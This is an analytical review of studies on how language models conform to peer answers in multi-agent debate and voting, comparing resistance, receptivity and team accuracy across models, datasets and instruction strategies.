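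Guessing can make less accurate models look more susceptible than they are. Suppose every model gives up 15% of the answers it knows and 73% of its lucky guesses. A model with 85% accuracy then gives up 18% of its right answers, and one with 60% accuracy gives up 28%, although both respond to peers in the same way. Guessing can't explain most of the relation on MMLU, because the actual differences between models are much larger and the correlation with accuracy hardly changed among the filtered answers (−0.62). On GPQA, the correlation weakened from −0.49 to −0.40.

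The same caution applies to the comparison between subjects. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, average conformity correlated at −0.92 with average accuracy. Models may conform more in the harder subjects because they have less knowledge of them, but also because more of their right answers there are guesses.

### Does size matter?

Hussain and Nielbo did not find that larger models conform less, even though larger models are usually more accurate. They measured size by active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each piece of text. The correlations between size and conformity were +0.01, +0.10 and +0.18 on the three datasets.

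Other studies find that larger models resist peer influence better. *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports conformity rates of 27.8% for models with up to 4 billion parameters, 10.4% for those with 7 to 14 billion, and 7.1% for those with at least 27 billion. The group of smallest models contained only two, including Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed unusually often. The large models' conformity rate fell with each additional peer that gave the right answer, while the rates for small and medium models barely fell until nearly half of the peers gave it.

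Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, tested five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with KAIROS, a benchmark that imitates a quiz contest. KAIROS shows the model four earlier rounds, then a new question with answers from three to six simulated peers, which either repeat or contradict the answer the model gave alone. Resistance rose from 67% for Qwen2.5 3B to 74% for Qwen2.5 14B, and from 64% for Llama 3.2 3B to 68% for Llama 3.1 8B. These rates include questions on which peers supported the model, so they cannot be compared with Hussain and Nielbo's. A later version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that larger models are more resilient than smaller ones.

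Yet the larger models in the first version mostly lost more accuracy. These figures combine its results for four types of question, weighted by the number of questions, for models without any extra training:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 53% |

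Song and colleagues describe the larger models as more fragile, partly because they have more right answers to lose. That alone could explain why the larger models lost more accuracy. A model that keeps 70% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones stays at 50% accuracy if it starts there, but falls to 56% if it starts at 64%. The simulated peers were also right only a third of the time, since each chose at random among three behaviours, one of which gave the right answer. Following such peers lowers an accurate model's accuracy more than an inaccurate one's, so the larger losses don't show that the larger models were more susceptible.

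The findings on size probably conflict mostly because the studies cover different ranges of model size. The smallest model in Hussain and Nielbo's pool has 14 billion total parameters, and in *LLMs Trust Their Own* most of the decline in conformity happens below that. Extra size adds a lot of knowledge in small models, but training seems to matter more among larger ones. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, has only about 3 billion active parameters and gave up 3.4% of its right answers on MMLU. Cohere's older Command R uses all of its 35 billion parameters and gave up 56.9%.

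High capability doesn't remove conformity either, since all six frontier models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested moved towards a group with a plausible answer.

### Misleading and correcting

Models of almost the same size can differ greatly in how much they yield to wrong answers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. Each model answered a question, read the answers of six simulated peers alongside its own first answer, and then answered again.

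| Model | Right answers lost when all peers gave the same wrong answer | Wrong answers corrected when all peers were right | Answers changed when all peers said they were unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% | 44.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% | 44.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% | 25.3% |

Qwen copied a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. Gemma ignored most wrong groups and nearly all correct ones. A ranking by resistance would put Gemma first, although it gained almost nothing from peers that were always right.

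Qu and colleagues conclude that agreement among peers misleads models much more than it corrects them. They compare a unanimously wrong group of peers and a unanimously right one with a mixed group, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models lost 15.6% of their right answers with the mixed group and 62.9% with the unanimously wrong group, an increase of 47 percentage points. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with the mixed group and 51.5% with the unanimously right group, an increase of 19 points.

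This comparison favours the paper's conclusion because the right answer was already the most common one in the mixed group, so moving to a unanimous right group is a smaller change than moving to a unanimous wrong one. Without the mixed group, the comparison is 62.9% against 51.5%, a much smaller difference.

In Hussain and Nielbo's data, by contrast, right peers changed a larger share of answers than wrong peers did. Four right peers corrected 59.6% of wrong answers on MMLU, 70.0% on GPQA and 94.3% on SimpleQA, while four wrong peers overturned 22.8%, 54.8% and 71.0% of right answers on the same benchmarks. The models were larger and couldn't see their own first answers, and either difference could have affected the result.

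Random changes may explain part of the rest. Llama and Mistral changed about 44% of their answers when no peer offered an alternative. With four options, a random change always makes a right answer wrong but makes a wrong answer right only a third of the time. Unstable models will therefore look easier to mislead than to correct, even if their peers don't influence them. Mistral lost 51.7% of its right answers with the mixed group, and only about ten percentage points more when its peers were unanimously wrong.

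A unanimous wrong group also changed 56.8% of already incorrect answers to match its own. These changes don't affect individual accuracy, but they can make a vote less accurate because a wrong answer is much more likely to win when many models share it.

### Resistance at the cost of receptivity

A developer with an accurate but easily moved model could try telling it to stand firm. Hussain and Nielbo tested several ways of doing this, each against four wrong peers and against four right ones. These are the average results on MMLU:

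| What the researchers changed | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| One of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| "Focus only on the question itself" | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| The model is "a confident, independent expert" | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| Change the answer only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Reconsider the question on its own merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
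| Work through the question step by step first | 77.5% | 61.8% |

In the first six rows, the model had to answer immediately, and these six points lie close to a straight line (R² of 0.88 on MMLU, 0.80 on GPQA and 0.90 on SimpleQA). On MMLU, receptivity falls by about two points for each extra point of resistance. The same downward slope appears within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all of them on the other two datasets, so the trade-off isn't a product of averaging over different models.

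Hussain and Nielbo argue that a model that must answer at once can rely only on its first impression and the peers' answer. An instruction can make it favour one over the other but gives it no information about which is right. They wrote the instruction about a specific reason to encourage changes only when the peers were right, but its results fell on the same line as those of the other instructions.

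A peer that gives the right answer supplies information. Replacing one of four wrong peers with a right one lowered conformity on MMLU by 7.5 points. A peer with a different wrong answer raised resistance by only 1.5 points on average, and it lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models.

Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that improved both averages, though the gains on MMLU as a whole were small and could be due to chance. The gains were clearer in the 20 subjects where one can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics, physics and accounting. Resistance in these subjects rose from 70.7% to 77.9%, and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither changed much in the 37 subjects that mainly require recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the overall pattern, but a rater unfamiliar with the study classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

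Reasoning did not always improve both resistance and receptivity, even when answers could be derived in principle. On GPQA, where the models rarely completed a correct derivation, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0. On SimpleQA, where answers cannot be derived, it also raised one and lowered the other.

It's doubtful that the gains in mathematics and similar subjects reflect better use of peers. Most models gave their first answers without reasoning, and the test had no condition in which they reasoned without peers. A model that gets an algebra question wrong at first may solve it once it works through the steps, and the test then records this as a correction by its peers. The same reasoning would also help it keep a right answer without judging which peers are reliable.

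Qu and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects, because their models reasoned both before and after seeing the peers' answers. Reasoning cut the share of right answers lost to a unanimous wrong group from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also cut the share of wrong answers corrected by a unanimous right group from 52.7% to 32.5%. Asking the models to reflect after their second answer cut these shares to 41.2% and 33.4%. These results don't refute the one on MMLU, because the models were smaller and mistakes that survive a first round of reasoning may be harder to correct. They do suggest that reasoning helps mainly by improving the models' own answers.

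### A strong model among weaker peers

Whether extra resistance is worth the lost receptivity depends on how often the peers are right. By the break-even condition for one model and one peer, yielding helps when receptivity divided by one minus resistance exceeds the model's odds of being right divided by the peer's. The same condition applies when a unanimous group replaces the single peer. With the average MMLU rates, the first ratio is 0.596 / 0.251, or about 2.4. A model with 85% accuracy has odds of 5.7, so it gains from yielding only if its peers' shared answer has odds of at least 2.4, or is right at least 70% of the time.

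Suppose the model has four peers, each right 65% of the time, and reconsiders only when all four agree on a different answer. The last two columns show the change in its accuracy, in percentage points, if the peers always give the same answer and if they make independent errors spread evenly over three wrong options:

| Source of the rates | Resistance | Receptivity | Peers always agree | Peers err independently |
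|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Nielbo, no instruction | 75% | 60% | −1.7 | +1.6 |
| Hussain and Nielbo, reconsider on the merits | 83% | 44% | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Hussain and Nielbo, reasoning first | 78% | 62% | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Qu and colleagues, no instruction | 37% | 52% | −13.7 | +1.3 |

If the peers always agree, their shared answer is only as reliable as a single peer's, at 65% accuracy, and their influence makes the strong model less accurate. More resistance halves that loss. If the peers err independently, all four are right on 18% of questions and give the same wrong answer on only about one in 1,800. Their agreement is then almost always correct, and extra resistance reduces the strong model's gain from it. Even a model as easily misled as the average in the study by Qu and colleagues would benefit from such peers.

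Real peers will usually fall between the two columns. They are also likely to struggle with the same questions as the strong model, which makes the results worse. If the peers that always agree are right on only 40% of the questions the strong model gets wrong, but are still 65% accurate overall, the loss in the first row grows from 1.7 to 3.0 points.

The calculation applies the average rates of each study's models to the strong model. Judging by Hussain and Nielbo's evidence, a model with above-average accuracy would probably resist its peers more and accept fewer corrections, so it would lose and gain less than the table shows. The calculation also ignores split groups, although a single wrong peer overturned 11.2% of right answers on MMLU.

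In a majority vote, like the earlier three-model example, a model's resistance to its peers matters most when they are split. A model that resists a unanimous group is outvoted, so its resistance protects only its own answer or a vote that gives it extra weight. Hussain and Nielbo did not test groups that divide evenly between two answers, where the strong model has the deciding vote. Conformity may well be lower in such groups, because in Hao and colleagues' experiment GPT-4o gave up far fewer right answers when two of its four peers contradicted it than when all four did.

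## Accuracy in teams of stronger and weaker models

Debate between a stronger model and weaker ones can make the team's vote more accurate but still leave it less accurate than the stronger model alone. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put one copy of GPT-4o-mini and two copies of Llama 3.1 8B in a team and gave them multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Alone, GPT-4o-mini got 82.6% right and Llama 55.6%. A majority vote on the three first answers got 65.0% right, and a vote after two rounds of debate got 68.0%, almost 15 points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

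Most of that loss came from the voting, as in the earlier three-member example. If the three models had made independent errors, the vote would have been right at least 72% of the time. The actual vote was right less often, presumably because the two copies of Llama often made the same mistake and outvoted GPT-4o-mini.

A fair test also has to account for computation. Three models that answer in three rounds produce nine answers, so they should be compared with a vote on nine independent answers, which is usually more accurate than a vote on three. The test needs a control group of models that reconsider their answers alone, as measurements of susceptibility do.

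### Teams of three

Wynn and colleagues tested every team of three that one can form from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 100 questions per dataset and repeated each test five times. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote before and after the debate:

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
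|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
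| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

The mixed teams lost accuracy in 15 of 21 cases. Wynn and colleagues stress that this happened even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. But teams with two copies of GPT-4o-mini lost at most 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The team of two Llamas and one Mistral is the clear example, losing 6.8 to 8.2 points on every dataset. A team of three Llamas, however, also lost 3.4 to 4.4 points, so Mistral accounts for only about half of the loss.

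Llama may be the kind of accurate but easily swayed member that, in theory, can hurt a team. On GSM8K it gave up right answers far more often than GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, or Mistral, the weakest. Yet the team of one Llama and two Mistrals gained 3.8 points on the same problems. Mistral alone solved only about a third of them, so its two copies had many mistakes to correct. In Reitich's experiment, too, Mistral fixed most of its wrong arithmetic answers after reading Llama's solutions. A team with an easily swayed strong model can therefore still gain accuracy if the weaker models correct more answers than the strong model gives up.

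On all three datasets, models gave up correct answers most often when neither peer agreed with them. A strong model will be in this position more often with weaker peers than with equally strong ones, so the pressure on it is greatest on the questions where the team most needs the strong model's answer.

These results don't show how much of the change came from peers, because there was no control group in which models answered again alone. Batra and colleagues included that control in *Who Convinced Whom?* and found that debate produced more unanimous wrong answers than reconsidering alone did. But their teams were made up of copies of one model, so the result is only weak evidence about teams of stronger and weaker models.

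### Debate against a larger vote

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debates with votes that used the same number of answers. They sorted 19 small open models into strong, medium and weak by individual accuracy, and formed 80 teams of three different models. Each team answered 100 questions from each of four datasets: simple arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. In the debates, each member answered alone, then revised its answer twice. In the votes, each member gave three independent answers, and the majority of the nine decided the team's answer.

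The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. The difference of 1.0 points is small but reliable, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.6, and a second set of questions gave almost the same result. The table breaks it down by the members' skill:

| Members | Debate | Vote on nine answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7 | 93.2 | +0.4* |
| Two strong, one middling | 92.5 | 92.8 | −0.3 |
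| Two strong, one weak | 91.7 | 92.2 | −0.6 |
| One strong, two middling | 90.3 | 91.5 | −1.2 |
| One of each | 90.6 | 90.9 | −0.3 |
| One strong, two weak | 87.4 | 89.3 | −1.9 |
| Three middling | 87.0 | 88.2 | −1.2* |
| Two middling, one weak | 84.9 | 87.1 | −2.2* |
| One middling, two weak | 80.8 | 83.7 | −2.9* |
| Three weak | 75.6 | 76.7 | −1.1 |

(An asterisk marks a difference whose 95% interval excludes zero.)

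The pattern fits the susceptibility theory only loosely. The three largest losses are all in teams that combine weak models with better ones. But teams with one member from each level lost just 0.3 points, even though the strong model in those teams had two less accurate peers. Each row is based on eight teams, so the order of the rows could partly be chance. Ferreira and colleagues didn't measure how susceptible the members were, so several other explanations remain possible.

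Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy increased the advantage of voting from 1.0 to 1.35 points. The increase was larger in teams built from two models, one of which appeared twice, where the advantage grew from 2.2 to 3.4 points because the weights reduced the weaker model's share of the vote.

The standard log-odds weights did badly. They suit questions with two options, where a model with 40% accuracy is worse than chance and should count against its own answer. On a question with four options, 40% is well above chance. For K options the weight should be

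log[p(K − 1) / (1 − p)]

where p is the model's accuracy. At 40% accuracy and four options, this gives +0.69 instead of −0.41. With the corrected weights, voting beat the teams of three by 1.1 points.

The exchange looks better when compared with the debaters' own first answers than with nine independent answers. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten of the teams. A vote on the three first answers averaged 84.6%, compared with 87.2% after one exchange and 87.4% after two. Further rounds added nothing. The team of three weak models gained most from the first exchange, rising from 61.5% to 74.2%, but then lost some of that gain. Using the extra computation for more independent answers would probably have been slightly better than letting the models see one another's answers.

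Debate was clearly more accurate than a vote of equal size in one other case. Five-member teams that included the weakest of four models twice scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU with debate than with voting. Averaged over all four datasets, the five-member teams showed no clear difference between the two methods.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that members made helpful changes to their answers in 7.6% of cases and harmful ones in 4.0%. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of a single model. Members would presumably have made some of these corrections without peers.

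### Mixed teams with a control for reconsidering

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested two kinds of mixed team, each with five copies of one model and five of another. Each member answered a question, then revised its answer twice. Members read the other nine members' answers and reasons before each revision, except in a control group, where they saw only their own. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which contains school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which contains questions from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics.

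| Team | Questions | After debate | After reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | GSM-Hard | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Hard | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B | GSM-Hard | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B | MMLU-Hard | 48.0% | 54.5% |

Debate did worse in three cases, by 1.3 to 6.5 points, and better in one, by 12 points. Each result comes from a single run with 100 questions per task, so the small differences mean little. The 12-point gain is more notable, particularly because all-Llama and all-Ministral teams reached only 39.3% and 20.7%, respectively, after debating the same kind of problem. This gain suggests that two different models can sometimes correct mistakes that neither would correct when debating copies of itself.

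Bertalanič and Fortuna instead emphasise that the mixed team of Qwen and Llama did 25.1 points worse after debate on GSM-Hard than a team of ten Qwens, which they call negative synergy. Debate can't explain this gap, because the mixed team was 26 points behind even when each model revised its answer alone.

That comparison seems to have another flaw. A single copy of Qwen got 25.6% of the GSM-Hard problems right on its first attempt, but in the mixed team, at least one of the ten members was right at first on only 19.3%, even though five of them were copies of Qwen. The mixed team probably had harder problems or different settings. Comparing debating with reconsidering within the same mixed team avoids this flaw.

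On MMLU-Hard, debate also reduced the share of questions that at least one member of the Qwen and Llama team got right, from 74.7% to 65.0%. When members reconsidered their answers on their own, the share rose to 81.3%. Yet in the last round of debate, more members switched from wrong to right (9.2%) than from right to wrong (7.0%). The drop in coverage and the net gain in right answers can both be true if members mostly corrected themselves on questions that many others already had right, and mostly abandoned right answers that only one or two members held.

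Some of the losses that researchers attribute to debate have a technical cause. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited replies to 350 tokens, ten copies of Ministral did 26.3 points worse on MMLU-Hard after debating than after reconsidering alone. By the last round, 82% of the debaters' replies broke off before giving an answer. With the 1,024-token limit that the two researchers used for their main results, the gap shrank to 3.3 points. Ferreira and colleagues had a similar problem when debates grew longer than some models could read. Fixing it reduced debate's average deficit relative to voting from 1.8 points to 0.1 in teams of copies of the same model. One should therefore check how many answers are missing before concluding that peers misled the models.

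### Identifying the expert and using it

A team can fail to benefit from its best member because it doesn't know which member that is, or because it knows but doesn't listen to that member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. They gave teams of four models three exercises from research on human groups. In two of them, NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after an accident. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president, and the information that every member has points to the wrong ranking.

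One member, the expert, privately received the information needed for a good ranking. Each team consisted of copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, copies of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. The members discussed the ranking for four rounds and then voted. In half of the runs analysed here, the team received a message identifying the expert and instructing everyone to start from its ranking. The score is the sum of the distances between each item's position and its correct position, so lower is better.

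| Exercise | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Loss from not identifying the expert | Loss from not using the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Survival | 14.76 | 25.08 | 25.35 | −0.27 | 10.59 |
| Lost at Sea | 20.00 | 31.83 | 30.59 | 1.24 | 10.59 |
| Student president | 2.53 | 6.13 | 4.57 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

The loss from not identifying the expert is how much the team improves when the message names the expert, and the loss from not using the expert is the gap that then remains between the team and the expert alone. Naming the expert barely helped in the two survival exercises but closed a good part of the gap in the third exercise. By contrast, earlier studies that Pappu and colleagues cite found that human teams match their expert once they know who it is.

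The loss occurs when three uninformed members discuss the ranking with one informed member. Discussion alone doesn't explain it, because when all four members received the expert information, the team scored 16.22, 19.11 and 1.78, about the same as a single expert.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. These were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics).

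| Benchmark | Best member alone | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 83% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA | 78.0% | 73% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 44% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 14% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 61% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

Teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert in the runs where nobody named the expert. The "expert" here is whichever member is right on each question, so these percentages compare the team with the last column rather than with its best model. The paper's headline applies this range even to teams that know who the expert is. When the expert was named, the shortfall on Humanity's Last Exam was 24%.

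Without any hint about the expert, the teams scored at most 2 points below their best single model on four of the five benchmarks, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 100 questions. On MATH-500, they scored 10.5 points below it. When the message named the expert for each question, the teams beat their best model on four benchmarks, but writing such a message requires knowing the answers.

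On three of the five benchmarks, teams lost more accuracy from not knowing which member was the expert than from failing to use the expert once named, while the reverse was true on the other two. Naming the expert gained 9 points on SimpleQA and left a gap of 2.3. It gained 12 points on MATH-500 and left 4, and gained 7 on GPQA and left 5.8. The difference from the survival exercises makes sense, since a model can check an argument about a mathematics problem more easily than a claim about what is useful on the Moon.

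Discussion improved on the simple vote every time, by 2 to 14 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 alone got 29% right and its three teammates got between 12.5% and 15%. The vote got 14%, and discussion raised this to 28%. The most likely explanation is that the weaker models often adopted GPT-5's answer, which is the favourable case in the theory, where the less accurate members change their answers. However, discussion also gave every model more chances to think, and there was no control group in which models reconsidered their answers alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra thinking.

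### Deference, compromise and persistence

To find out why the teams made poor use of a named expert, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the behaviour in 30 conversations from each ranking exercise. For the other members, it distinguished deference (adopting the expert's view) from compromise (proposing something in between). For the expert, it distinguished persistence (keeping its position) from flexibility (adjusting to the others). Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

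In one Moon Survival conversation, a member wanted to move a heating unit up to seventh place. The expert refused, saying that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits already regulate temperature. Another member acknowledged these points and then proposed eighth place. This is close to DeGroot averaging, and it gave the less-informed members a large influence on the result.

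The table shows how the frequency of each behaviour correlated with the team's shortfall from its expert, so a positive number goes with worse results:

| Behaviour | Moon Survival | Student president |
|---|---|---|
| Others defer to the expert | −0.44 | −0.68 |
| Others propose a compromise | +0.55 | +0.69 |
| Expert adjusts to the others | +0.58 | +0.61 |
| Expert keeps its position | not significant | −0.57 |

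The correlations for Lost at Sea pointed the same way but could be due to chance.

The third row is the most direct evidence in these studies that a team does worse when its best-informed member yields, but it is only a correlation. The conversations seem to come from all three types of team, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini may differ in how readily they adjust and how well they rank. An expert that misunderstood its information might also have had good reason to adjust. Compromise by the others and flexibility by the expert probably occur in the same conversations, so it is hard to tell from the data which of them lowers the team's performance.

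The shortfall grew as the teams grew from two to four to eight members. This would happen even if all members had equal influence and none persuaded another, because one expert's share of an average falls from a half to an eighth. A similar dilution protected the teams from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team fail, the result hardly changed. The teams seem to have discounted any member whose answer was far from the rest, whether it was right or wrong, which Pilgrim and Becker call herding.

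### Leaving a wrong majority

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* examines what happens when most of a team is wrong. The models solve puzzles by working out whether each character always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either. They discuss one character at a time and may then revise their view of that character.

The stronger models were much better at abandoning a wrong answer they shared with the majority. When in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, compared with 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of the teams. These rates don't measure how often a lone model that is right keeps its answer when the others disagree. On that point, the paper reports only that models kept a correct minority position more readily than they gave up an incorrect one.

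The paper also uses a regression across 745 puzzles to estimate what predicts a team's final accuracy. The accuracy of the first answers mattered most. Whether the strong model began in the minority made no detectable difference after controlling for initial accuracy and other features. If strong models regularly gave in to a weaker majority, starting in the minority should lower accuracy. The regression may have missed such an effect because it combines cases in which the strong model was right with cases in which it was wrong.

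Debate produced larger gains in this experiment than in any of the other studies. The share of teams with a completely correct solution rose from 17.3% to 69.3% on puzzles with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% on puzzles with eight. Two features of the design probably explain part of the gain. First, the team votes on each character separately, which can combine three consistent solutions into an impossible one. Before the debate, the vote on four-character puzzles was right only half as often as the average member (17.3% against 35.3%). Second, the debate makes each model work through the puzzle step by step, and the main results don't include a comparison with models that did this alone. But the average member's accuracy also rose, from 35.3% to 77.1%, so better voting can't explain the whole gain.

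### Can debate leave expected accuracy unchanged?

Choi and colleagues use a simple rule for updating beliefs to derive their result that debate leaves a model's accuracy unchanged on average. A model has a positive number for each possible answer. Its probability of giving an answer is that answer's number divided by A, the sum of all the numbers. In each round, the model receives n answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's number each time that answer appears.

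Let p be the model's probability of giving the right answer and p̄ the average probability among the n models whose answers it sees. On average, np̄ of those answers will be right. So the expected probability after the round is

(Ap + np̄) / (A + n) = p + [n / (A + n)] × (p̄ − p)

If p̄ equals p, the second term vanishes and the expected probability stays at p, which is the theorem. Otherwise, expected accuracy falls for a model that is better than the group average and rises for one that is worse. On average, the update is DeGroot averaging with a weight of n/(A + n) on the group, so a model with a small A is easily moved. Because A grows by n in every round, all the models become harder to move as the debate continues.

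A team might have one strong model that is right with probability 0.8 and two weaker models that are each right with probability 0.5. Their average accuracy is 0.6, and every model sees all three answers.

| A of the strong model | A of each weaker model | Strong model after one round | Weaker models after one round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.700 | 0.525 | 0.583 |
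| 9 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.550 | 0.617 |

When all the models have the same value of A, the average accuracy doesn't change, although the strong model becomes less accurate and the weaker ones more accurate. The average falls if the strong model is the most easily influenced, and rises if the weaker ones are. Choi and colleagues extend their result to unequal teams with a group-level measure, "collective intelligence", whose expected value stays constant. The table shows that the plain average doesn't always stay constant, so their theory doesn't rule out an effect of susceptibility in these teams.

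Debate can make a majority vote less accurate without changing the accuracy of the individual models. If three copies of a model are each right 70% of the time on a question, independently of one another, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If debate makes all three agree without changing their individual accuracy, the vote is right 70% of the time. This would explain why debate lowered the vote's accuracy in many of the experiments by Choi and colleagues while the models' average accuracy stayed nearly flat.

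Another premise is that models only count answers. If they can recognise a good argument or find their own mistakes, the right answer should gain more support than counting alone would give it. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one, which doesn't fit pure counting. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, copies of GPT-4o also gained somewhat more from one another's reasoning than from answering again alone. For unequal models, the condition derived by Bause and colleagues is more useful because it allows influence to shift towards whichever member is better on a question.

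Choi and colleagues tested teams whose members played different roles, such as lawyer, programmer and doctor, but were all the same model, Qwen2.5 7B. On GSM8K, voting without debate was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% to 80.3% after debates in which every member read all the others' answers. On medical questions, these debates did better than the vote by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Roles may change how a model reasons, but they don't create the differences in knowledge between a small model and a large one.

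### Changing how readily models agree

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) used instructions to change the susceptibility of Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whereas the studies discussed so far left models' susceptibility unchanged. The study tested eight versions of a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The lowest level describes a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree, and the highest describes a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even when that reduces accuracy.

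Debates produced the worst results when all debaters were highly agreeable, and the best when a peacemaker debated with a troublemaker. This matches the mathematics for averages, in which a member's influence depends on how its susceptibility compares with the others'. In debates that ended with a judge's decision, the judge's level of agreeableness made little difference. The main findings concern the mix of levels, so they don't show whether it was better for the stronger or the weaker model to be the troublemaker, which is the question the theory addresses. The instructions may also change accuracy directly, because telling a model to reason independently could make it reason more carefully.

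Without such instructions, the mixed teams did fairly well. On 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, Qwen alone got 66.5% right and Llama 62.9%. The results for debates without a judge were:

| Team | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0% | 85.9% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 70.4% | 84.9% |
| Three Llama | 65.2% | 84.5% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 65.8% | 81.0% |

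Replacing one Qwen with the slightly weaker Llama did not lower accuracy, and both mixed teams of three beat Qwen alone on MMLU-Pro. The two models are close in accuracy, so any harm from unequal skill would be hard to detect. The comparison with a single model also can't separate the benefit of the exchange from the benefit of having three votes. The pair did worse than Qwen alone on both datasets, and a pair has no majority to settle a disagreement.

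Yao and colleagues also report how often a disagreement "collapsed", meaning that at least one member was right at first but not all were right at the end. In the team with two Qwens and one Llama, this happened in 27.5% of such disagreements on MMLU-Pro and 43.3% on CommonsenseQA. The measure overstates the damage because it counts a debate as collapsed even when two of the three members end up right, which makes the vote correct.

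Choi and colleagues tested a more precise intervention, in which a program prevented any copy of Qwen2.5 7B that had given the right answer in a debate from changing it. This set resistance to 100% and left the copies free to correct their mistakes. After five rounds, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% in ordinary debates and 76.9% for a vote without debate. The 82.9% is an upper limit, since the program must be given the right answers and each round gives a copy another chance to find one. The result does show that losing right answers during a debate reduces accuracy. But the intervention protected all five copies equally, and the copies were equally accurate.

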